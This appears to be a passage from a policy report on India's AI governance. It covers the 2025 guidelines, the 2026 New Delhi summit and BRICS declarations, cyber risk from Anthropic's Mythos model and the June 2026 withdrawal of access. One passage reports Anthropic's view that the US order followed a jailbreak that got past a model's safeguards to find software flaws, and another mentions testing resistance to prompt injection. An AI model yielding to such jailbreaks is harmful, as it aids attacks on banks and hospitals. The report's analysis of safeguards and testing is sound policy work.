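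The Information Technology Act does not settle the American company's position either. The Act protects intermediaries, but not those that start a transmission, choose its recipient or change the content. The committee doubts that this protection covers many AI systems, since they generate content themselves. Even if the company were not protected, the patient would still have to show that it had broken some other law.

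### Who can hold a model's developer to account?

The committee favours relying on existing law because many AI harms are already illegal. A person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. An employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool may break laws that protect disabled people, transgender people or members of disadvantaged castes. Existing regulators also know their own industries, and voluntary measures can show which safeguards work before the government makes any of them compulsory. The committee concludes that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks", but it does not rule out new rules.

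This is a good argument for deployers like the hospital in Nagpur and the bank in Pune, which operate in India and answer to Indian authorities, but it is much weaker for the developer of a general-purpose model. The committee says that India generally governs applications of AI and does not regulate "the underlying technology itself". None of the laws it describes requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, share the results or delay a release. Most of them apply after someone has been harmed, which would be too late to prevent an attack on a power grid.

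The government has acknowledged part of this gap. In December 2025, Jitin Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that the Governance Guidelines did not introduce independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies with statutory powers. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) records the same reply. The title's claim is hard to defend because the guidelines are non-binding, and only existing laws can forbid anyone to deploy an AI system.

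Ravindran answered that the committee had deliberately avoided the word "regulation". He told reporters, "We don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption." The committee also sees voluntary measures as a first step, which regulators could later turn into mandatory minimum requirements. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said at the launch that the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act quickly if it urgently needed one.

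That reply is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, such as bias in lending, because regulators can study complaints and then tighten the rules. It is less convincing for frontier risks, where the first clear evidence could be a disaster. The committee also expects any mandatory requirements to be enforced by regulators that supervise banks, insurers and telecom companies, not foreign AI laboratories.

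MeitY has since proposed a partial remedy. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a draft amendment to the ministry's rules for online platforms would require intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk losing their legal protection. MeitY would have to state the legal basis for each advisory and which intermediaries it covered, both of which were unclear in March 2024. But the amendment would apply to a model's developer only if the developer counted as an intermediary, which the committee had asked the government to clarify.

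By April 2026, some officials wanted to go further. They said the new governance group would probably push for a legal framework covering every company that offered AI tools in India, including developers of large language models (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). The government's position on a separate AI law changed later that year.

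## The New Delhi AI summit of February 2026

Three months after MeitY published the Governance Guidelines, India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The first summit concentrated on severe risks from frontier models. The New Delhi summit was about "impact", meaning the use of AI in fields such as farming, health care and education, and the declaration that governments endorsed does not contain the word "safety". AI companies also voluntarily promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages.

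### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, India, China, the United States and 25 other countries signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. Governments and companies also agreed that states would help test the next generation of models before release. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to plan for severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and access to computing.

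The change shows up in the wording of the declarations. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), counts how often each one refers to "AI safety".

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
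| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | Nigeria, South Africa |

Word counts are a crude measure of priorities, but the move away from "safety" is clear and began before India took over as host. Days after the Paris summit, Britain also dropped the word, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued after these changes, and Singh and colleagues report that such institutes now test models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats.

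### Three sutras and seven chakras

The Indian organisers built the summit around three themes: people, planet and progress. They called these sutras, the word the Governance Guidelines also use for their seven principles. Seven working groups, called chakras, were organised under the themes, and each produced something for the leaders to endorse or note.

| Working group | Main outputs |
|---|---|
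| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook on workforce development |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge about AI adoption |
| Safe and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |
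| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to computing, data and models |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI |

Only the third group dealt mainly with risk. Its name included the word "safe", but the matching part of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The group's main proposal seems to have changed names too. Singh and colleagues call it the AI Safety Commons and describe it as a global repository for testing and evaluating AI systems in the Global South.

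Such a repository could be useful. If a university had already put several hundred Marathi attacks in the Commons, the bank in Pune would not have to write its own, and a bank in Nairobi could adapt them to Swahili. But attackers could also read a public collection, and developers could train their models to pass its tests, so testers would need to keep some tests private.

The summit ran from 16 to 21 February and drew about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries, and 22 heads of state or government. Most of the exhibition and many of the sessions were about applying AI, and Indian developers launched several models there.

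### What governments endorsed

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, devotes about 100 words to security. Governments agreed that secure, trustworthy and robust AI is "foundational to building trust" and that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

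The text does not specify the security aspects. It does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or evaluating models before release. It creates no duties. Governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" the working groups' outputs, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The passage on security was settled before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces, has the same wording on security as the final declaration. That draft was already a revision, so negotiators may have removed stronger language earlier. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that observers expected the declaration on the Friday, but it did not appear until late on Saturday, 21 February. The security wording did not change during that delay.

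Counts of the endorsers vary, mostly because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The embassy's list has 89 names (87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency). It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries plus the two organisations, though another essay in their collection gives roughly 92 for countries and organisations combined.

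Every member of the G7 endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Singh and colleagues regard the American and British endorsements as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI, since both countries had refused to sign in Paris.

The declaration was a diplomatic success, but it committed its signatories to very little. At the summit, the United States said it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally, and the declaration proposes none. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement partly because that statement did not go far enough on national security. The New Delhi declaration's sentence about "potential security aspects" hardly answers that objection, so Britain probably signed for other reasons.

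### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues put the number of signatories at 13. *The Big Picture*, a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. All four Indian signatories had received support from the IndiaAI Mission.

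#### Usage data

Under the first commitment, companies will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) describes these as statistical insights. For example, a company might sort a sample of conversations by task and publish only the number in each category. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the purpose is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.

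The Asia Group reports that companies should publish these insights by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. They can report through the Hiroshima process, the G7's arrangement for developers of advanced AI.

This could be valuable to a country that depends heavily on software exports. If the figures showed that Indian clients were using models to write code they previously bought from Bengaluru, the government would have some warning before the job losses appeared in official statistics. The commitment would do less for frontier safety because it concerns economic use. A company could fully honour it without publishing how often people had tried to use its model for a cyberattack.

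#### Testing in more languages

The second commitment is to strengthen testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Singh and colleagues' account of it includes no minimum number of languages and no required score for models. A company that added one Hindi test and a company that built full test suites for all 22 scheduled languages could therefore both claim to have met the commitment.

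*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment the first of its kind and a "massive step forward", but stresses that it is non-binding. Bhatia, Wisniak and their colleagues work for digital-rights groups and universities in India, Europe and the United States, and they drew on a meeting they held at the summit. They cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

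Translating English tests would not fill the gap. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a medical test written in a Western country, where tuberculosis is much less common than in India. The test might contain no questions on the disease, so a model could pass a Hindi translation without anyone having checked its advice on the symptoms. A better method is to write the questions with people who know the setting. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with India's community health workers, who told them which terms patients use and how long an answer should be.

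Bhatia and colleagues also want outside researchers to run tests without the threat of legal action. Some developers already give outsiders access but choose the evaluators themselves. Where a company does its own testing, the group wants it to publish detailed results regularly and explain what it has fixed.

This second commitment could improve frontier safety more than its wording suggests. A developer that tested its safeguards in Marathi could have caught the weakness that exposed the Pune bank. But the commitment covers how well models work in different languages, so a developer could keep it by checking only that its model explains loan terms correctly in Marathi. A small addition, asking the signatories to test refusals and resistance to prompt injection in each language, would have served both the Indian agenda and the older one from Bletchley Park.

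### What has followed

The companies' usage data is not due until the Geneva summit. At least one company, Anthropic, had begun this work before it signed the commitment. Its figures on Indian use of Claude come from conversations in November 2025, so they are a good example of the data the commitment covers but not a result of it. Governments will find it hard to combine the results if each company defines tasks in its own way.

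The language commitment has no comparable deadline, so it is harder to judge. The Inspect India Evals framework, published in July 2026, gave developers more Indian tests to choose from. A company could show progress by running those tests and publishing the scores.

The Global AI Impact Commons had made the most progress of the summit's outputs by April. It describes projects in a standard format, with their results, partners and costs, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy them. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection needs permanent funding and staff to check new entries, and they suggest adding projects that failed. Carnegie India helped create the Commons, so it is not a neutral judge of the collection's value, but its advice to include failures is sensible, because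 a ministry considering buying an AI tool can learn as much from a hospital that abandoned the tool as from one that kept it.

At the summit, companies announced plans to invest more than $200 billion, including $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Enterprises by 2035. Most of the money is for data centres. Data centres in India do not need a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and MeitY's 2023 guidelines on their energy use are only advisory. India has signed the summit's principles on energy-efficient AI, but those are also voluntary.

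India also set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The IndiaAI Mission would have only about 58,000 even after its planned expansion, so the government will almost certainly miss the target unless it includes chips outside the mission.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued in March that a United Nations dialogue on AI would determine whether the summit's principles became enforceable standards. The American position makes enforceable standards unlikely for now. Singh and colleagues also see little interest among the leading AI countries in an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy.

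### Vaishnaw's case

The Indian government's best short statement on frontier safety is Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month as the summit. The foreword endorses evaluations and capability thresholds, which is more specific than anything in the declaration. Vaishnaw also wrote that the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence, and that countries should address these gaps "alongside innovation".

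The report's second ministerial foreword is by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety. Narayan wrote about trust, adoption, prosperity and a shared understanding of what AI can do, but did not mention dangerous capabilities or thresholds. Judging by the two forewords alone, India might seem more concerned about frontier risk than Britain. Forewords are a poor guide to what governments do, but the Indian foreword makes it hard to argue that India's ministers were unaware of frontier risk or dismissed it.

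Vaishnaw's main argument is that safety in India and the Global South depends on inclusion and "institutional readiness", though the one-page foreword does not develop the point.

Inclusion matters because safeguards can fail in languages the developer neglected, and people who cannot afford good systems may turn to worse ones. The gap in use is still wide. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

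Institutional readiness matters because someone has to act on a warning. Suppose an American developer discovers that its new model can find flaws in hospital software, and tells governments before release. The warning will make a country safer only if its cyber agency is capable enough, and its hospitals well staffed enough, to repair the software in time. This is the strongest part of Vaishnaw's case, and it applies to frontier risks as much as to everyday ones.

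Other parts of his list are less clearly connected to safety. He called for "responsible openness" of AI models, which would help Indian researchers inspect them and start-ups build on them but also makes safeguards easier to remove. Cheaper computing can make safety tests more affordable, but people may use it only for other purposes.

India's own record looks weakest on readiness. When Vaishnaw wrote the foreword, the IndiaAI Safety Institute had not published a test of any model, and the national incident database did not exist.

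### Was frontier risk pushed aside?

The consultancy DGA Group contrasted the New Delhi summit with Bletchley Park and wrote that AI safety "was not a core summit theme" (*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape*, 2026). Fortune reported that the week was "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and that some people who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance left with mixed feelings.

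The timing strengthens the criticism. Narayan wrote that the *International AI Safety Report* would be showcased at the summit. Its findings on cyberattack and biological misuse showed that the evidence for severe risks had grown since Bletchley Park, yet governments had cut their discussion of these risks to one sentence that did not name them. The summit also brought the heads of the leading AI companies together with more than 20 national leaders, which would have been a good opportunity to ask how the companies were keeping the promises they had made in Seoul.

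Supporters of the Indian approach reply that the earlier summits left out most of the world. Only 28 countries signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and only ten signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which India did not join. Singh and colleagues argue that the makers of frontier models should not define the global conversation alone, and that development is a legitimate basis for international cooperation on AI. On this view, development should not have to wait until governments have dealt with safety.

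The complaint about exclusion is fair for the first two summits but less so for Paris, where 58 countries endorsed a statement that still referred to AI safety six times. New Delhi did not include everyone either. The embassy's list has 12 African countries but not Nigeria, the continent's most populous.

The reply also explains why India added subjects to the agenda, but not why governments dropped the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. A declaration with seven themes had room for a sentence on such testing, and Vaishnaw had already written one in his foreword. Governments most likely left it out because a vaguer text was easier for the United States to sign, though no published account of the negotiations confirms this. India may have valued American support more than a non-binding sentence, which would have been a defensible choice.

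The two sides are closer on what should come next. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to start talks on a shared scientific institution, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently. Evaluations are expensive, and Singh and colleagues note that large companies and a few state-backed institutes do most of them. A shared institution would give countries like Kenya and India access to frontier testing, which the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits did not.

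### The BRICS declaration of September 2026

Seven months later, India also hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa but not the United States or Britain. They met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 under the theme "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

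On AI, the BRICS leaders began by recognising that it presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. MK's critical newspaper column, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), summarises the rest as a call for access, safety, security and international cooperation, particularly for the Global South, together with promises on digital skills. In May, the BRICS foreign ministers had already paired AI's economic promise with a call for cooperation to make it more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

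If MK's summary is accurate, the BRICS leaders included safety as one of several aims, which the February declaration did not do. They also acknowledged that AI carries risks, but they did not propose any limits on the development of frontier models.

In 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI under Brazil's chairmanship. They wanted governance that would "mitigate potential risks" and meet the needs of all countries, with the United Nations at its centre. The February declaration does not mention the United Nations, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept.

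American objections cannot fully explain why the February declaration was so mild. The United States had no say in the BRICS text, which also contains no firm commitments on frontier models. China, which develops some of the world's most capable models, belongs to BRICS, and President Xi Jinping used the September summit to propose cooperation on open-source AI and large language models. For most of the other members, as for India, access to advanced AI was the more pressing concern.

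## Cyber risk and the June 2026 loss of access to American models

Access to advanced AI became an urgent security problem for the Indian government in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Indian ministers told banks to prepare for attackers with similar tools, and asked the United States to let Indian defenders use the model. On 12 June, an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. Indian customers lost access to one for almost three weeks and to the other for longer.

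### How a model that finds flaws threatens a bank

Almost all large programs contain mistakes, and a few of these let an outsider read or change data without permission. Such a flaw is a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it. Finding one usually takes an expert a long time, but a model that reads code quickly greatly shortens the search for both defenders and attackers. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said Mythos had found flaws in widely used software that people had missed, or had left alone because a repair seemed unimportant or too expensive, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

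Speed matters as much as the number of flaws. Suppose the bank in Pune needs 30 days to install a repair after the software's maker releases it. Attackers also learn from the release that a flaw exists. If they need 40 days to work out how to exploit it, the bank finishes ten days before they do. If a model helps them do it in three, the bank is open to attack for 27 days. These figures are invented, but an Indian fintech executive described the same problem to Kawale and Panda (2026) for *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*. The executive said that companies have always found and fixed flaws, but now have to install the fixes much faster.

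Many banks also run the same software, so one flaw can threaten all of them. In May, Infosys was looking to repair Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Officials said Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies checking how their products would stand up to Mythos. The officials did not make clear whether the companies were using Mythos itself for the checks.

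### What the finance minister and the Reserve Bank told banks

On 23 April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the heads of India's banks for a meeting she chaired with Vaishnaw. She asked them to take all necessary measures in advance to secure their computer systems, customer data and money, according to ThePrint's *FM urges bankers to brace for AI threats amid Anthropic concerns* (2026). She called the threat unprecedented and wanted better coordination between financial institutions, the state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She later said in Pune that India needed "something new, something far more versatile" to counter such threats, according to Outlook Business.

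The Reserve Bank told banks and the other companies it regulates to compare their defences with its advice on frontier AI, get their boards to approve the results, and draw up a plan with dates for closing the gaps, all by the end of June. Kawale and Panda's account of the order comes from unnamed people familiar with it, but Swaminathan J, a deputy governor, confirmed publicly that the bank had issued advisories. Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* quotes him as saying that the bank remained "mindfully prepared". Kartik Shinde of the consultancy EY India said companies under the securities regulator had to carry out the same exercise.

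The exercise included testing systems with AI, but Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for the last 18 days before the deadline. Shinde advised starting with internet-facing systems and using any capable frontier model.

The Reserve Bank's *Financial Stability Report*, its regular review of threats to the financial system, classed AI as a new form of operational risk, according to Lalitagauri Kulkarni's column in Business Standard. Operational risk is the danger of losses from failed systems, staff mistakes or outside events. The category suits AI because it covers both an attack on a bank's software and the failure of a service the bank relies on.

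In July, Sanjay Malhotra, the Reserve Bank's governor, urged banks to adopt AI and strengthen their cybersecurity, as Mirza (2026) reports in *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*. AI can help a bank spot fraud and find security flaws, but adopting it also gives the bank more outside suppliers to supervise. A group of ministries was working on a cybersecurity strategy for the whole financial sector, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*. The planned strategy had more than 50 recommendations, including common standards for reporting incidents and rules on suppliers.

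Most of these warnings were about what attackers might do. In November, however, the home ministry's cybercrime centre warned that criminals were already using AI agents to break into financial systems, steal money and erase the evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). Webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) names CERT-In as a joint source of the warning. The warning is stronger evidence of a threat to Indian banks than anything officials had cited in April, though it does not show that the criminals had a model as capable as Mythos.

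### CERT-In's drills and its "war room"

CERT-In, the national cyber agency, warned in a high-severity April alert that frontier AI was changing the nature of cyber threats, as Lokmat Times reported in *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid 'Mythos' concerns* (2026). In May it issued a blueprint for protecting digital infrastructure, and in June it issued guidelines for equipment makers and technology providers. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, listed these steps for the Lok Sabha on 30 July, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). He said the June guidelines required companies to adopt AI-assisted security testing, continuous monitoring and plans for installing patches, but he did not mention any penalty for companies that ignored them.

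The agency also held ten drills on frontier AI attacks in June and July. They involved 1,470 people from 345 organisations in fields such as power, banking, transport and health, about four from each organisation. Security teams can learn from a drill of that size whom to call and what to shut down first, but they cannot use it to find the flaws in their organisation's software.

CERT-In set up what Krishnan called a "war room", a closed computing environment where staff used other AI models to look for and fix flaws in code. He described it as a "dry run" for Mythos. He also urged government departments to spend at least 15% of their technology budgets on cybersecurity, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026).

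Krishnan's estimate of 60–70% for these substitutes has been reported as two different claims. IANS (2026) reported it as a share of the testing exercise, while Gupta quotes him as calling the models "60-70% as capable as Mythos". Neither version comes with a test to support it. Even on the generous assumption that the substitutes find 65 of every 100 flaws Mythos would find, an attacker with a better model could still exploit the other 35 and may need only one of them.

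The government was also considering a single command centre under MeitY to coordinate the response across national and state agencies. Aryan (2026) reports in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that officials expected the time to respond to threats to shrink drastically within months. The centre was still a proposal in July, and its powers were to come from an AI law that the ministry had not finished drafting.

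### Early access to Mythos

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The Takshashila Institution (2026) pointed out that the group was entirely American, although many of the companies ran engineering and support offices in India. Nasscom asked Anthropic to include Indian technology firms. The government brought up Indian access in its talks with Washington, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

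In early June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Fewer than ten were Indian, some public and some private, according to unnamed sources cited in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. KNN India named CERT-In as a possible participant. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so Indian organisations were joining late but had a lot to gain.

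It is less clear how much they managed to do. Swaminathan said on 5 June that the Reserve Bank was still waiting for details, and in mid-June fintech companies were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. Aryan reports that Indian agencies had Anthropic's latest models only briefly before the American order stopped foreign access. In July, Krishnan said India was still negotiating access. Most likely, Anthropic selected a few Indian organisations in early June, and the order interrupted them when they had barely begun.

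CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos by 3 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced the model. Ministry sources said the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The agency was using limited data in an isolated environment. This is a reasonable precaution, since running secret code through a foreign company's model may expose weaknesses in that code. Fintech executives had the same worry about their own systems.

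### The withdrawal of 12 June

In June, India lost access to Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, and Claude Mythos 5, a newer version of the restricted model. Anthropic had just launched both when the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, the company could not apply the restriction to only some users, so it shut both models down for everyone.

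Anthropic said the American government had not given it details of the security concern. It believed the order resulted from a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which people could use to find software flaws. It said these flaws were simple and other public models could find them too. Anthropic obeyed the order, but in a statement reproduced by the security company Indusface, it objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on these grounds. This is Anthropic's account, and the American government may have had evidence it did not share.

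Everyone in India who used Fable 5 lost access to it, from individual subscribers to software exporters. The order restricted people by nationality, so it applied even to Indian customers whom Anthropic already served from Amazon's data centres in India, and to Indian engineers working in California.

There is no public count of the Indian companies affected, but some were clearly vulnerable. CRED, a large Indian financial technology company, relied on Claude for its most critical coding work, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its expansion to India. Emergent, a service that builds software from a user's description, had reached two million users with a product "built entirely with Claude", as Anthropic wrote when it opened its Bengaluru office. Neither company is on record as losing service in June. Anthropic withdrew only its two newest models, so a business with a working product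 could probably go back to an older version of Claude. Companies that had moved to Fable 5 as soon as it came out would have had the most trouble.

Some customers elsewhere left altogether. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies.

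Access returned in stages. According to Kulkarni, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions got it back in less than two weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the government. India regained Fable 5 on 1 July. But Mythos 5 was then available only to the original Glasswing partners, so the Indian organisations chosen in June still had no access to it.

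### Why officials count a cut-off as a danger

Indian officials saw a danger in losing a model that people had come to depend on, whereas most discussions of AI risk are about what a model might do. Krishnan raised this in Washington on 25 June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for AI and computer chips. He wanted to know what the Americans' concerns were and how their technology could be relied on in future. He said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was going to use the technology in public services.

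ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) lists three possible causes of a cut-off: a change in foreign policy, a new export rule, or a supplier's commercial decision. The damage would depend on how heavily an organisation relied on the model. If the Pune bank's assistant only answered questions, customers would wait longer on the phone. But if the bank had closed half its call centre and let the assistant block stolen cards, a sudden loss would leave customers exposed to fraud.

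When a government cuts off foreigners' access to a powerful model, Indian cyber defenders comply and lose it, while criminals can use stolen accounts or a different model. A restriction meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks could therefore weaken the defence of Indian hospitals and banks, even if it hindered some attackers.

India's concern about losing access also conflicts with one aim of frontier AI safety, which is that developers can withdraw a model within hours if they discover after release that it is dangerous. Withdrawing a dangerous model quickly makes people everywhere safer, and a guarantee of uninterrupted access would make that harder. India has better reason to want fair rules about who loses access and who regains it first than to want a promise that no model will ever be withdrawn.

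### Would an American assurance hold?

Krishnan said the Americans had explained to him in Washington how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He did not say what made a country a trusted partner or whether the Americans had put anything in writing.

The promise had mixed results over the following months. Fable 5 returned within a week, but other countries regained access too. Mythos 5 did not return in that time, and on 13 July Krishnan still described export controls as a hurdle. CERT-In's access in November was progress, but it took more than four months and covered only one agency.

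Two of the experts Gupta interviewed wanted clearer rules. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said India should ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the company AI&Beyond, warned that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool.

A published framework would let Indian companies plan, and would make it harder for Washington to tie access to an unrelated trade dispute. It would not have prevented the June withdrawal, because the order applied to all foreign nationals, including citizens of America's closest allies. A promise of notice might help more. If the United States agreed to give 60 days' warning, except in an emergency, before restricting a model that public services already used, a ministry would have time to switch to another. The exception would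 be large, since the American government presumably considered the situation in June an emergency.

### Would a second supplier help?

Krishnan said that he and the Americans had agreed on the need to reduce dependence on any single place or source. For AI models, where the suppliers are based matters more than how many there are. A bank that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI can cope with a breakdown or a price rise at either company, but it has no protection if Washington restricts both.

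Chinese open-weight models offer more independence, because a company that has downloaded the weights keeps them whatever any government does later. Indian companies were looking at GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run more cheaply on computers in India. But Bindra cautioned that the United States might see widespread use of these models as a geopolitical signal. That would be a problem for India's government as it tries to qualify as a trusted partner.

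Switching models is also slow. Gupta reports that experts thought companies that had left Anthropic were unlikely to return quickly, because changing models requires new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Keeping a backup model requires the same work. The Pune bank, for example, would have to run its Marathi attack tests on two models instead of one.

A cheaper precaution is to make sure essential services can run without any AI model. The bank could keep enough staff to block cards by phone and leave the old menus in its app. EconoTimes' *RBI Deputy Governor Urges Banks to Strengthen Technology Resilience* (2026) reports that in November Swaminathan told bankers their planning should cover keeping services running and overseeing outside providers. He was speaking about technology in general, but following his advice would also leave a bank better prepared to lose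 a model.

### Can an Indian model replace the lost service?

Krishnan said in July that "there is no other option but to build domestic capacity" in models, data and computing infrastructure, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). This might work for some tasks but not others.

An Indian model such as Sarvam's could take over much of the Pune bank's customer service. It would make more mistakes on difficult questions, but the bank could pass those questions to its staff.

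Claude is much harder to replace in software work, its most common use in India, because even Sarvam's best model is well behind the frontier. A software exporter that switched to it would probably work more slowly than competitors abroad that still had Fable 5. No Indian model is a plausible substitute for Mythos in finding serious software flaws. CERT-In would not have spent half a year seeking access to Mythos if one were.

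Gupta reports that the ministry was speeding up work on Indian frontier models. Such a model is unlikely to catch up with American models soon on the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and training it would still require imported chips, which are also subject to export controls.

Krishnan's plan looks stronger as a way to build skills. People who know how to check a payment system with one model can do it with another, and they can judge whether a supplier's claims are true. CERT-In's war room was a start on building these skills, but its frontier models were almost certainly foreign, so its staff would have to find new tools if another order covered those models too.

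### Anthropic's laboratory in India

On 3 December, Anthropic announced that it would open an "applied frontier AI lab" in India in early 2027. A small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, research institutions and non-profits, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced the lab during a visit in which he also met Krishnan. The announcement mentioned no signed agreement with the government.

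The first projects could include government portals and stronger cyber defence, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). Anthropic said it was already helping CERT-In use AI for defensive work and helping the National e-Governance Division, which builds digital services for the government, modernise how it develops and runs them.

The laboratory's effect on India's dependence will vary by project, because some uses of Claude produce something lasting while others need the model every day. The right-hand column below is an estimate of what would happen to Anthropic's existing Indian projects if access to Claude stopped.

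| Indian partner | What it uses Claude for | If access stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | Cyber defence | Flaws already repaired would stay repaired, but the search for new ones would slow down |
| Indian Institute of Science | Antivenom research | Earlier results would remain |
| Digital Green | Advisory notes for farmers | New notes would stop until it changed models |
| Pratham | Support for teachers | Any tools that ran on Claude would stop |
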